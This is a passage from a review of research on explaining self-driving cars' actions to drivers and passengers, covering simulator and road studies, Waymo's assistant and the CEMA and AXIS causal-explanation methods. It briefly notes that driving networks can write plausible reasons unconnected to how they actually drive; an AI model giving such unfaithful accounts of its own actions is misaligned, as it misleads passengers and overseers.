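
A system that uses model reconciliation chooses an explanation by estimating what a particular listener believes. In most experiments in cars, researchers have taken a simpler approach: they write a few messages or design a few displays, test each one on a group of people and compare the results. These messages and displays can't adapt to an individual, but the experiments can separate the effects of wording, detail and timing.

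The results depend partly on whether the person is responsible for driving. At level 2 automation, the car steers and controls its own speed, but a driver has to watch the road and take over when the car makes a mistake. At level 4, the car needs no driver within a defined area, so everyone aboard is a passenger. A warning that makes a driver more alert may only worry a passenger, who can't act on it.

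### What the car is doing, or why

Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, tested spoken messages on 64 students in a driving simulator at Stanford University. The students drove a 12-kilometre course themselves, but the car braked automatically when a hazard such as debris or a jaywalker suddenly appeared. Each student drove with one of four versions:

- **No message:** The car braked without a spoken explanation.
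- **What the car was doing:** "Car is braking."
- **Why:** "Obstacle ahead."
- **Both:** "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead."

The researchers recorded how long the drive took and counted collisions, speeding incidents, missed stop signs, traffic light violations and the times a driver strayed over the edge of the road. Only straying over the edge differed significantly between the groups. Drivers who heard only what the car was doing strayed 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who also heard the reason. Among drivers who were not told what the car was doing, hearing the reason made no difference.

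Koo and colleagues suggest that the message "Car is braking" made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they may have paid less attention to steering, which was still their job. This is plausible, but the experiment did not measure who drivers thought was responsible. The statistical evidence is also weak. The reported test result corresponds to a p-value of about 0.011, which would not be significant after a standard correction for testing six measures.

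Drivers who heard the reason rated the car higher on a scale that combined how intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable it seemed. Koo and colleagues also report that drivers felt worst with both messages and best with only the reason. That finding is hard to rely on because the printed averages run opposite to the scale the paper describes. The researchers recommend giving both messages when safety is at stake and only the reason otherwise.

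In *What and When to Explain?*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023) drove passengers on real roads and used mixed reality to add explanations to their view. One display showed what the car's software perceived, another showed which parts of the scene it attended to, and a third combined the two. Showing what the software perceived improved trust, perceived safety and situation awareness without adding mental effort, even though the display did not explain why the car acted as it did. Kim and Kim (2025) summarise this research programme in *Human-centric Intelligibility for Automated Vehicles* and conclude that passengers need to know what a car is doing more than why.

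The two results conflict less than their wording suggests. Koo's "why" message, "Obstacle ahead", told drivers what the car had detected. Kim's perception display gave passengers the same kind of information in pictures. The attention display was a heatmap marking the regions of an image that influence a neural network. Viewers had to work out for themselves why those regions mattered. Both studies therefore support telling people what the car has detected on the road. Neither compared this with a full explanation of why the planner chose an action.

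In *TimelyTale*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used the Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden person drives while passengers believe the car is driving itself. This lets researchers study passengers on ordinary roads without relying on experimental software to drive them. Kim's team cites an earlier comparison in which passengers responded similarly to a hidden driver and to real automation, but warns that the hidden driver has to drive consistently and that passengers have to believe the car is automated.

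Another limitation of the method is that the display showed what software perceived, but a person chose when to brake and turn. The experiment could therefore show whether passengers liked the display and found it useful, but not whether it gave them an accurate understanding of an automated planner.

### When a detailed explanation reveals an error

*A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024), from the Oxford group that published the 2021 survey, tested what happens when a car describes the road incorrectly. In a virtual-reality simulator, 39 people each took three rides of about four to five minutes. The car announced objects on the road and gave reasons for its actions, such as "Stopping because cyclist stopped on my lane."

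A separate program produced the first draft of each explanation:

1. A model made of decision trees predicted the car's action from a description of its surroundings. The researchers had trained the model on labelled driving data.
2. The program compared the prediction with the simulator's record of the correct action. If they matched, it traced the path through one representative tree and scored the importance of each condition along the way.
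3. It kept the conditions that scored above a threshold, merged them and put them into a sentence template.
4. If the prediction was wrong, the program used the simulator's record and a set of hand-written rules to choose the reason.

The researchers then edited the wording and timing. The explanations were post-hoc, since the decision trees did not drive the car. This did not matter for the experiment, which was meant to control exactly what passengers heard.

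On one ride, the explanations were vague. The car called every traffic light a "traffic sign", every pedestrian a "road user" and everything else that moved a "vehicle". On the other two rides, the explanations were specific. One of these rides had a single wrong explanation out of 22, which called a car a van. On the other, 12 of 24 were wrong. For example, the car called a pedestrian a cyclist and said a green light was off. The researchers based the errors on published records of objects that image-recognition systems tend to confuse.

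None of the errors affected the driving. The car obeyed the rules and avoided collisions on every ride, so passengers could learn about its mistakes only from what it said. They could not take control, but they could press a button whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe. The average results were:

| Measure | Vague | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety (out of 7) | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
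| Anxiety (out of 7) | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over (out of 7) | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses per ride | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

Passengers were significantly more anxious and pressed the button significantly more often on the ride with many errors than on either of the others. They also felt less safe on it than on the specific ride with one error. They wanted to take over significantly more than on the vague ride, but not significantly more than on the specific ride with one error.

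Perceived safety was almost the same on the vague ride and the specific ride with one error, so the results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that vague explanations made people feel less safe. Anxiety was also almost the same on these two rides, so specific language did not worry people by itself, but they became anxious when it revealed frequent mistakes.

Vague wording hides such mistakes because it can be true even when the car has misread the scene. If the software mistakes a car for a van, "vehicle ahead" is still correct, whereas "van ahead" would reveal the error. If it classifies a green light as switched off, calling the light a "traffic sign" hides the error. Passengers who hear only general words can't tell from them whether a car often confuses cars with vans. One passenger said that with general words "it feels like the vehicle has a better understanding" of its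 surroundings.

*Visualizing Detection Algorithms of Highly Automated Vehicles* (Brandt, 2025) cites earlier work showing that poorly chosen explanations can make people trust a car too much and become complacent. Omeiza and colleagues note that misclassifying an obstacle could matter in more complicated traffic, because a motorcycle and a bicycle look similar but can move differently. A passenger who becomes anxious after hearing 12 mistakes in a few minutes may therefore be reacting sensibly.

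Vague explanations can also confuse passengers. Six of the 39 people described them as unintelligible, and one wanted to hear whether the traffic light was red or green. It might be better for the car to state its uncertainty, for example by announcing an obstacle that it can't identify, but the study did not test this. Engineers and remote operators would still need the specific classification, even when it is wrong.

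### What a display adds

A display can show many objects at once, and passengers can ignore it. Schneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2026), in *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction*, tested one in an autonomous shuttle in Germany. Eighteen passengers rode with a visualisation of the shuttle's driving data and 18 without it. Each trip lasted about eight minutes in real traffic, with a safety operator aboard as German law requires.

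Passengers who had the display rated the shuttle significantly higher for ease of use, enjoyment and sense of control. Ratings on the other scales, including trust, perceived safety and transparency, did not differ significantly. Schneider and colleagues conclude that the display improved people's understanding of the shuttle's actions, but they did not test understanding, and transparency, the closest measure, did not reliably improve. The display gave passengers no actual control, so the higher rating for control reflects only how they felt.

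With 18 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on trust. Higher trust would not necessarily have been good, either. In *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning*, 216 people watched a video of a real ride with different visualisations added, and the results suggested that people trusted automated vehicles too much. Participants also responded less well to visualisations that predicted what other road users would do.

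Drivers need a display for a different purpose. In a level 2 car, the software may fail to detect a hazard and give no warning, so the driver has to notice the failure. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, studied this with 48 experienced drivers in a moving simulator. Each driver used one of four versions of a display projected onto the view ahead:

- **No additional information:** The driver saw only the road.
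- **Detected objects:** Coloured boxes and labels marked the road users, signs and obstacles the car had detected.
- **Planned path:** A green line showed where the car intended to go over the next three to five seconds.
- **Both:** The display combined the boxes with the path.

Each drive included six failures. In one, a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked vehicle. During a failure, the display omitted the box around the hazard, showed the car's path as a green line running into it, or both. No alarm sounded, so the driver had to notice the error on the display.

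Drivers who saw only the boxes rated their situation awareness 0.61 points higher than drivers without a display, and significantly higher than drivers who saw both the boxes and the path. The average rating was 5.2. The path had more effect on trust. Compared with no display, it raised trust by about 16 points when shown alone and about 21 points when shown with the boxes. The average trust score was 46.

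Drivers took over successfully in about 85% of the failures, and the type of display had no significant direct effect on their success. Darkness and hidden hazards made success less likely. Drivers with better situation awareness were more likely to succeed, and Wang and colleagues argue that the display may help indirectly by improving awareness. The study had only 12 drivers per display, so it would probably have missed a medium-sized direct effect.

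The increase in trust is less clearly good. Drivers rated their trust after each failure, and the planned path raised it even though the car had just failed to avoid a hazard. They may have trusted the car more because its intentions were easier to see, which could be reasonable if they were also ready to intervene. But trust rose most with the combined display, which improved awareness less than the boxes alone did, so a manufacturer that judged the displays only by trust would have chosen the combined display over the boxes.

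All the drivers had also practised with an unannounced failure before the experiment, so they knew what to look for. Someone whose car has driven without trouble for months would probably be slower to notice a missing box.

### When the car should speak

Speech can reach someone looking at a phone, but it also interrupts them. The timing of an explanation can affect trust. Lionel Robert, who worked on a University of Michigan study, says in DBusiness' *Trust in Autonomous Cars Increases When Vehicles Explain Actions Before Executing* that explanations built trust only when people heard them before the car acted. Kim, Hwang and colleagues cite two earlier experiments with similar results.

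A car that explained everything in advance would talk constantly, so one option is to speak only when the traffic is risky. In the 2023 on-road study, Kim and colleagues compared constant explanations with ones that appeared only in risky situations. They concluded that a car could use an estimate of traffic risk to decide when to explain, especially when passengers felt overwhelmed.

Risk is an imperfect guide to what passengers want to know, because even a harmless detour can puzzle them. TimelyTale recorded when passengers wanted an explanation during real drives, along with data about the road, the car and the passenger, and used these data to train a model to predict such moments. The car's motion and the passenger's physiological signals were among the most useful inputs. This suggests that a car could offer an explanation after an abrupt movement or a change in those signals, without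 first working out everything the passenger believes. However, an explanation given when a passenger wants one may still not improve their understanding.

In *When 2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) tested whether a car should sometimes delay a message or stay silent. Forty-one people rode as passengers in a virtual-reality simulator while they watched the road, did a phone task with regular breaks or watched a video. The car either spoke as soon as each event happened or followed a selective policy based on the event and the passenger's activity. The researchers fixed the policy in advance, so the car did not have to detect what passengers were doing.

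The table shows the selective policy and the average ratings out of 7. In each pair, the first number is for immediate speech and the second is for the selective policy. A lower interruption score is better.

| Event | Passenger's activity | Selective policy | Interruption | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Silence | 3.68, 1.49 | 4.71, 2.39 |
| Work zone | Watching the road | Silence | 3.90, 1.63 | 3.85, 2.51 |
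| Emergency vehicle | Phone task with breaks | Immediate speech | 1.90, 2.46 | 5.88, 5.93 |
| Later arrival time | Phone task with breaks | 20-second delay | 4.02, 2.56 | 3.98, 4.22 |
| Blocked drop-off point | Watching a video | 20-second delay | 4.34, 2.51 | 5.10, 4.78 |
| Mild slowdown | Watching a video | Silence | 4.39, 2.20 | 3.56, 2.44 |

Across all six events, the selective policy reduced the interruption rating from 3.71 to 2.14. Trust was almost unchanged, at 4.96 compared with 4.95, but perceived usefulness fell from 4.51 to 3.71. All the significant losses in usefulness came from the three events where the car stayed silent. This is partly a result of how usefulness was measured, since a silent car is unlikely to be rated highly for giving useful information.

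Delaying a message worked better. Passengers felt less interrupted by both delayed messages and thought their timing more appropriate, with no significant change in usefulness. A change in arrival time is still worth knowing 20 seconds later, but a warning about an approaching emergency vehicle may not be. Passengers rated immediate speech about the emergency vehicle as useful under both policies.

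The car's silence was ambiguous to passengers. Some did not want the car to describe a pedestrian they could already see, but others had been using the messages to check that the car had noticed what they had. One said that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event." People who trusted automated cars more before the study were much more favourable towards the selective policy, and the correlation between their prior trust and how appropriate they found the policy was 0.79.

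A small, silent visual signal, such as a pedestrian highlighted on a screen, might provide this evidence without interrupting anyone. Hamid and colleagues did not test a display alongside the speech, but the idea fits Kim's finding that passengers benefited from seeing what the car perceived. The signal would not help someone who is watching a video.

### Drivers' own theories

When a car doesn't explain its behavior, drivers come up with their own explanations. For *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 people in the United States who had owned a car with driver assistance for at least six months, 12 of whom drove Teslas. The researchers call the mental models these drivers had built from experience "folk theories."

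Many of the drivers' theories concerned what the car could see. One driver thought busy city streets overwhelmed it because it sensed too many moving things. Another thought it stopped working on empty roads in Montana and North Dakota because it needed constant input. A third had seen the car swerve around a deer but drive straight through large boxes and potholes. A fourth decided it would avoid only things that looked like traffic cones.

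Drivers used such theories to decide when to rely on the car. One avoided the automation near crowded boardwalks, where people constantly crossed the road. His functional understanding of when the car struggles might keep him safe even if his structural understanding of why it struggles was poor. The theory about empty roads is riskier, because a driver who believes it might expect the car to work well wherever there is plenty of traffic.

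The drivers could not explain some of the car's behaviour. Several described phantom braking, in which the car brakes hard for no visible reason. One suspected that the shadows of overpasses caused it, and another wondered whether the camera had mistaken something for a hole in the road. Neither could check, and none of the drivers knew whether other people had the same problem in the same places.

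Perry and Ammari think drivers have useful knowledge but few ways to share it, and they argue against treating their theories mainly as a problem that better explanations would solve. One driver lived on a gravel road where his car often jerked. He repeatedly pressed a button that sent a recording to the manufacturer, and after a software update the car handled the road better. He never learned whether his reports had caused the improvement.

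A manufacturer had blamed an accident on a driver who chose the shortest following distance. Another driver used the same setting because other cars cut in front of her when she left a larger gap. An explanation could not have fixed her problem, because she already understood what the setting did. She needed a safe option for the roads where she drove, or advice on choosing between the risks of following closely and being cut off.

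This supports the view that explanation is not enough, but explanation still matters. Perry and Ammari want drivers to be able to find out which sensor inputs made the car brake. They also propose better ways to report problems, shared records that show whether many cars fail in the same place, and clearer responsibility when a car hands control back to a driver. An accurate record of phantom braking could settle whether a shadow caused it. Shared records could then show whether the problem was common enough to need a repair.

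The study is limited because most participants were men and most owned Teslas, and because the researchers did not compare the drivers' theories with the cars' software. It shows what the drivers believed and how they acted on those beliefs, but not how often they were right.

In *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026) add that these drivers are responsible for systems they can't fully understand or control. They cite a study based on 103 interviews with Tesla users. Some users knowingly bypassed the check that their hands were on the wheel, while others used the automation in unsafe conditions because they were inexperienced or unsure of its limits. Better explanations might help the second group, but the first already knew they were breaking the rules.

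Mukherjee and colleagues also cite the Oxford experiment as evidence that detailed explanations can make a supervising driver's job harder. The experiment did not test this, because its participants were passengers who could not take over. Hearing about errors might make a driver more anxious but also quicker to intervene.

### What robotaxi passengers see and hear

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, informs passengers mainly through a screen in the car. It shows a simplified live drawing of the road, including nearby vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and the car's planned path. Short messages explain some waits, such as a stop for a red light or for someone crossing.

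The drawing shows passengers the information that Kim's team found most useful, and the planned path, which in Wang's study raised trust. It can reassure a passenger that the car has noticed a cyclist without a voice interrupting their phone call. But it shows only part of the planner's reasoning. If the car takes an unfamiliar street, the passenger can see the new path but not why the car rejected the old one. A simplified drawing can also hide errors, as vague words can. If a screen uses one shape for cars and vans, passengers can't tell when the software has mistaken one for the other.

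A conversational assistant could answer such questions, and Waymo has worked on one based on Google's Gemini language model. In December 2025, the software researcher Jane Manchun Wong found instructions for this assistant in the code of Waymo's app. They allowed it to answer general questions, adjust features such as the temperature and music, and describe broadly how the "Waymo Driver", the company's name for its driving system, senses its surroundings. But the assistant was supposed to keep itself separate from the Waymo Driver and not explain or speculate about what the car was doing on the road, such as why it had just braked. Waymo may have changed these instructions since.

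This restriction makes sense because a language model without the planner's records could only guess at the cause, and in Besch's study of a robotic arm such guesses were often wrong. A wrong answer about a near miss could also mislead an investigation or create legal trouble for the company.

But the restriction means passengers can't ask the car's assistant, the only part of the car that can hold a conversation, why the car did something. Waymo could allow a limited set of answers taken directly from the driving system's log, such as that the car stopped because it detected a pedestrian. When the log contains no clear reason, the assistant could say that it doesn't know. Passengers would get less than a full explanation, but they could ask about the events that puzzled them, which the designers of a fixed display cannot anticipate.

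## Finding the causes of a car's action by simulation

A driving log can show that a car detected a slower vehicle and then changed lanes, but not whether it would have changed lanes without the slower vehicle. CEMA (Causal Explanations in Multi-Agent systems) tests this by simulating the same traffic scene many times with variations. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023) developed it at the University of Edinburgh and describe it in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*. CEMA explains one action in one scene, whereas COGLE used counterfactual experiments to find out what a drone could do in general.

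The researchers applied CEMA to a planner called IGP2, which predicts where nearby vehicles are heading. IGP2 then simulates sequences of manoeuvres and scores each one on journey time, acceleration, collisions and whether the car reaches its destination.

### From a question to an explanation

In the main example, a car is driving in the right-hand lane. Another vehicle cuts in front of it and slows down to turn right at a junction, and the car moves to the left lane. A passenger asks why. The process has six steps:

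1. **Encoding the question.** The researchers write the question by hand as a vehicle, an action and a time, because CEMA does not interpret ordinary speech.
2. **Rolling back time.** CEMA returns the scene to a moment before the lane change.
3. **Simulating alternatives.** It runs the traffic forward 100 times. In each run, it draws a destination and path at random for every other vehicle, favouring the likelier ones, and IGP2 chooses the car's manoeuvres.
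4. **Labelling the futures.** It marks each simulated future 1 if the car changes lanes and 0 if it does not. It also records the planner's scores and simple facts about the other vehicles, such as whether one is braking.
5. **Measuring the differences.** It calculates which scores and facts go with the lane change.
6. **Writing the answer.** A rule-based program turns the top-ranked cause into a sentence.

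One of CEMA's two kinds of explanation is goal-based, or teleological. It states what the action achieves, such as arriving sooner. For each score, CEMA takes the average in simulated futures with the lane change and subtracts the average in those without it. The score with the largest difference, positive or negative, becomes the main reason.

A mechanism-based explanation describes what in the traffic led to the action, such as another vehicle slowing down. To find these causes, CEMA uses logistic regression, a statistical method that predicts a yes-or-no outcome from several factors and gives each a weight. CEMA then selects the factors with the largest weights as the causes.

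The two kinds also need different starting points. For goals, CEMA rolls back to just before the lane change, while for mechanisms it goes back further, to before the car's previous action, so that the simulated futures can also differ in whether the other vehicle cuts in. It then analyses the time before the lane change separately from the time during and after it, because the same behaviour may make a lane change more likely at one moment and less likely at another.

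In the example, CEMA answers that changing lanes will shorten the journey. When the passenger asks why, it replies that the other vehicle will be slower, and then that this vehicle will brake and turn right. It can also say that the car would have gone straight on if the other vehicle had never cut in.

### A worked example

Suppose CEMA has simulated 100 futures and recorded, for each one, whether the vehicle ahead slows and whether a vehicle behind speeds up. The numbers here are invented.

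| Simulated behaviour | Futures | Car changes lanes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead slows | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| Vehicle ahead does not slow | 40 | 6 | 15% |
| Vehicle behind speeds up | 50 | 28 | 56% |
| Vehicle behind does not speed up | 50 | 26 | 52% |

The car is 65 percentage points more likely to change lanes when the vehicle ahead slows, but only 4 points more likely when the vehicle behind speeds up. Logistic regression expresses these effects in odds. Fitted to one factor at a time, it gives a weight of ln[(48/12) / (6/34)], or about 3.1, for the vehicle ahead and ln[(28/22) / (26/24)], or about 0.16, for the vehicle behind. CEMA fits all the factors together, so its weights would differ somewhat, but the vehicle ahead would clearly rank higher. The mechanism-based answer is "because the vehicle ahead slowed down".

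To find the goal of the lane change, CEMA simulates another 100 futures from just before it. Suppose the car takes an average of 22 seconds to reach its destination when it changes lanes and 27 seconds when it doesn't, and the other scores hardly differ. The goal-based answer is then "to arrive sooner". A full explanation could combine the two answers: "I changed lanes to arrive sooner, because the vehicle ahead slowed down."

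### Does it find the right causes?

Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA on four simulated scenes: the lane change, a turn at a junction, a roundabout and a merge into a queue. The causes it selected agreed with explanations that the planner's designers had written earlier. In a version of the first scene with 20 vehicles, CEMA had 180 factors to choose from, most of them irrelevant, and still identified the same main causes.

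CEMA reruns the planner that made the decision, unlike the surrogate model for underwater vehicles and the decision trees in the Oxford passenger experiment. CEMA's explanations are still post-hoc, but they are more likely to be faithful because any unusual behavior by the planner should also appear in the simulated futures.

In all four scenes, the goal-based answer was about journey time. A passenger who kept asking would keep hearing that the car was trying to arrive sooner. They would learn more from the mechanism-based answers.

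### Ratings from 200 people

For comparison, the researchers asked 54 people to watch short animated videos of driving scenes and explain the car's behaviour in their own words. From the 408 explanations of the four test scenes, the researchers chose 25 good ones per scene. Another 200 people then watched two scenes each. For each scene, they gave ten explanations a score out of 5 each, drawn from that scene's 25 human explanations and five from CEMA.

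About half of these people saw CEMA's explanations in bold and knew that they came from the car. The paper's main text says that CEMA did significantly better than the human explanations when its answers were not marked in this way. But the estimates in the paper's appendix imply the opposite. For people who had never used a self-driving car, they give these average ratings:

| | CEMA | Human explanations |
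|---|---|---|
| CEMA's answers marked | 3.31 | 3.15 |
| CEMA's answers not marked | 3.09 | 3.10 |

CEMA's small advantage appeared only when people knew which explanations came from the car, so they may have rated those explanations higher because of their source. Across both conditions, the difference between CEMA and the human explanations was not significant. Matching a selection of good human explanations is still a respectable result for sentences that a program generated from rules.

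The evidence on trust is weaker. On five-point scales, people who answered questions about trust after reading the explanations scored 0.11 points higher than people who answered them before. Everyone read a mixture of human and CEMA explanations, so the increase may not be due to CEMA. The analysis also treats each person's nine answers about trust as if they came from different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

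Trust remained low overall. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that people preferred a more cautious car, as several participants had said. An accurate explanation may not reassure someone with that preference. In one scene, for example, the car did not stop at a junction because stopping would have taken longer. Gyevnar (2024) acknowledges in *Building Trustworthy Human-Centric Autonomous Systems Via Explanations* that CEMA still needs to calibrate people's trust to what the car can do, and proposes using language models to help.

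### Explaining a car by its purpose

The four scenes came from a set of 14 that the group used to study how people explain driving. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024) report the results in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*. Each of the 54 participants watched seven scenes. For each scene, they said what the car did, why it did this instead of something else, what had influenced it, and what changes to the scene would make it act differently.

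The researchers kept 1,347 answers after removing unusable ones. A new group of 382 people rated the 986 answers that went beyond description, with five to seven raters per answer. The researchers released the answers and ratings as a dataset called HEADD (Human Explanations for Autonomous Driving Decisions).

People rated goal-based and mechanism-based answers slightly but significantly higher than counterfactual ones, which described how the scene could have been different. The best predictor of a high rating was how much an answer seemed to refer to the car's goals or intentions. Telling the writers that the car drove itself made no difference to the ratings. Even when the researchers asked only for a description, 38% of the answers mentioned a purpose, such as waiting to let pedestrians cross.

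Earlier research had found that people preferred counterfactual explanations. In one experiment, a program judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving, and people were more satisfied when told how many drinks would have kept the person under it. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that people think of a car as having aims, and that a simple counterfactual leaves those aims out.

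The comparison was somewhat unfair to counterfactuals, however. Raters judged how well the answers explained the car's behaviour, but to produce counterfactuals, people were asked for changes to the scene rather than an explanation. Some struggled to think of any changes.

The results fit CEMA, which uses counterfactuals to find a cause but usually states the cause or the goal in its explanations. However, the study measured only which explanations people liked, and the researchers leave open whether goal-based ones help people predict what a car will do. They also warn that language about what a car "wanted" could draw attention away from its designers after an accident.

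### When is a correlation a cause?

CEMA ranks causes by how strongly they correlate with an action across simulated futures. To justify treating that correlation as causal, Gyevnar and colleagues rely on a psychological model by Tadeg Quillien and Christopher Lucas, in which people imagine other ways events could have gone and pick out the factors that vary with the outcome. The model is a good reason to expect people to find CEMA's answers natural, but people's causal judgements can be wrong.

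The simulation provides a better justification because CEMA draws the other vehicles' paths at random, much as a medical trial assigns treatments at random. If the car changes lanes more often when the vehicle ahead takes a slow path, the path probably caused the difference. But a path combines several behaviours. A vehicle about to turn right also brakes, so the simulations may not show whether the turn or the braking mattered.

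The argument is weaker for goals, because the planner decides when to change lanes. In an invented example, the car mostly changes lanes in futures where the traffic is already slow:

| | Car changes lanes | Car stays in lane |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead slows | 48 futures, average 22 seconds | 12 futures, average 26 seconds |
| Vehicle ahead does not slow | 6 futures, average 21 seconds | 34 futures, average 20 seconds |

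When the vehicle ahead slows, changing lanes saves four seconds. But the overall average is 21.9 seconds with a lane change and 21.6 without one, so CEMA's calculation would make the lane change look slightly slower. Rolling the simulation back to just before the action makes this error less likely, because all the simulated futures then share the same past. Comparing the two choices under identical traffic would avoid the problem.

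A more direct test is to change one thing and run the scene again, as researchers did on the road when they removed the traffic cone. But removing one object at a time can also miss causes. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated car that crashes on a track with six obstacles. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to cause the crash, but so are 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 alone therefore doesn't prevent the crash, but removing 1 and 3 together does.

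A sufficient explanation is a smallest set of causes that reproduces a failure, and a necessary explanation is a smallest set whose removal prevents it. Engineers need a sufficient explanation to recreate a crash and a necessary one to prevent it.

*Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) takes the opposite approach and adds each object alone to an empty scene. If two vehicles would each force the car to stop at a junction, this method finds both causes. Removing one vehicle at a time would find neither, because the car would still stop for the other. But adding objects one at a time would miss the three obstacles that cause a crash only in combination.

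Testing every combination becomes impractical, since 20 objects can be present or absent in more than a million ways. Yaacov and colleagues use an approximate search instead. CEMA limits the work by sampling possible futures, and in the lane-change scene it identified the right causes even from a small number of them. This could matter to a passenger who wants an answer before the car's next manoeuvre.

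### Letting a language model question the simulator

CEMA needs a model that assigns probabilities to what other vehicles might do, and such a model is not always available. The Edinburgh group's later method, AXIS, needs only a simulator in which it can override a vehicle's actions. Gyevnar, Lucas and colleagues (2025) present it in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*. A language model receives the passenger's question and a written record of the scene, and then chooses which experiment to run. It can:

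- add a vehicle
- remove a vehicle
- make a vehicle act differently from a chosen moment
- ask what a vehicle was doing at a particular time

The simulator runs the experiment and returns the result as text. The language model drafts an explanation, then chooses another experiment or stops, with a limit of ten rounds. For the lane-change scene, one model's experiments showed that the car stayed in its lane when the other vehicle did not cut in and when it was absent. This is stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation, because the model changed the suspected cause and kept the rest of the starting scene the same.

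The researchers tested AXIS with five language models on ten scenes and 22 questions. They compared its explanations with those the same models wrote from the record alone. Average correctness was higher with AXIS for every model, for example rising from 3.59 to 4.23 out of 5 for OpenAI's o4-mini. With four of the five models, AXIS's explanations also made it easier to predict the car's goal. Predictions of the car's next action improved with two models and got worse with three.

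These scores came from another language model, Claude 3.5, rather than from people. It compared the explanations with ones written by experts. The comparison between AXIS and the models without a simulator also favoured AXIS, because the researchers reported its best-scoring explanation from all the rounds, while the other models had only one attempt. With 22 questions, one answer changes the prediction accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points.

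The language models also introduced errors. Llama 3.3, for example, sometimes removed an unrelated vehicle late in the process and then based its explanation on that result alone. Gyevnar and colleagues plan a study with people, and acknowledge that a language model is a biased judge of what people prefer. The model they used as a judge gave low marks to explanations without exact times and distances, though passengers may not want those details.

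Separate evidence suggests that a model should run experiments instead of imagining them. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) examines driving models that process images and text and reason about counterfactuals by themselves. Hiding an object that mattered changed the models' decisions about as often as hiding one that did not. People changed their decisions only when the hidden object mattered.

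### How accurate must the simulator be?

All these methods depend on the simulator's accuracy. If it models other drivers as always braking for a merging car, when some don't, it will incorrectly predict what would have happened if the car had merged.

To test how far CEMA depends on accurate predictions, Gyevnar and colleagues made the predictions progressively worse, and found that the importance of the causes changed little. They replaced each behaviour's predicted probability θ with (θ + α) / (1 + dα), where d is the number of possible behaviours. As α grows, the probabilities move closer to equal. With three behaviours, a probability of 90% falls to 77% when α is 0.1, and to 34% when α is about 32, the largest value they used.

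This helps answer the concern that CEMA needs precise probabilities, but the test changed only how often each behaviour occurred. It did not make the vehicles move unrealistically or add behaviours that the simulator lacked. For example, changing α cannot produce a cyclist who swerves around potholes if the simulator has none.

Real driving data can't fully settle whether a simulator is right. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) points out that a recording contains only one outcome, so nobody can observe what would have happened if the car had acted differently. The paper therefore tests counterfactual predictions inside another simulator. Engineers can at least replay the original scene unchanged and check that the simulated car does what the real one did. If it doesn't, they have little reason to believe the results from altered versions of the scene.

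CEMA's own tests were all in simulation. The closest test on real traffic is in *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles* (Howard, Hawes and Kunze, 2025), which uses a different method. The program first estimates from a driver's action how much the driver seems to value speed, a safe distance and staying in lane. It then plans for that driver twice, once in the traffic as recorded and once in a simulated version where another vehicle acted differently. If the two plans differ enough, the program counts the other vehicle's action as a cause.

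Howard and colleagues tested this method on 115 scenes from overhead recordings of German motorways, and it did notably better than their previous one. To score it, they assumed that two vehicles close together in the same lane influenced each other and that the other vehicles in the scene did not. This is reasonable on a motorway, but it may not match the drivers' actual reasons for braking. With a self-driving car, researchers could compare the program's answer with the planner's records.

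## Driving models that write out their reasons

CEMA and AXIS find reasons for a car's behaviour by simulating the scene again. Some neural networks instead write a reason as they plan a path. A vision-language-action model takes in images and text and outputs both text and driving actions, so the network that moves the car left can also write that it is doing so to avoid some cones. A passenger could read this immediately, without the need for a simulator. But a network can learn to write sensible reasons and drive well without the reasons affecting how it drives.

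### Learning from onlookers' explanations

*Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) describes an early system from the University of California, Berkeley. The researchers started with 6,984 dashcam videos of people driving, more than 77 hours of footage. They asked online workers who knew US driving rules to imagine being driving instructors and write what the driver did and, in a separate box, why. For example, a car moved into the left lane "because the school bus in front of it is stopping". The resulting dataset, Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation (BDD-X), covers more than 26,000 actions.

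The system has a controller, which predicts how the car should accelerate and turn, and a text generator. The controller divides its view of the road into 240 regions and gives them weights, known as attention, that add up to 1. It combines the regions into a summary, y = Σ αᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ describes region i and αᵢ is its weight. The weights narrow down the possible causes of a prediction, because a region with almost no weight can hardly affect it. However, some heavily weighted regions may also have no effect, and the researchers left the filtering that would check this for later work.

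Kim and colleagues distinguish introspective explanations, which draw on the system's internal state, from rationalisations, which justify its behaviour afterwards. They compared three text generators, all of which received the controller's predicted acceleration and turn:

- **Shared attention:** The generator uses the controller's own weights.
- **Matched attention:** The generator has its own weights, but training penalises it when they differ from the controller's.
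- **Rationalisation:** The generator has its own weights and no such penalty.

In one scene, the controller's attention was on the vehicle ahead. The introspective versions wrote that the car in front was moving slowly, while the rationalising version wrote that the car was turning right.

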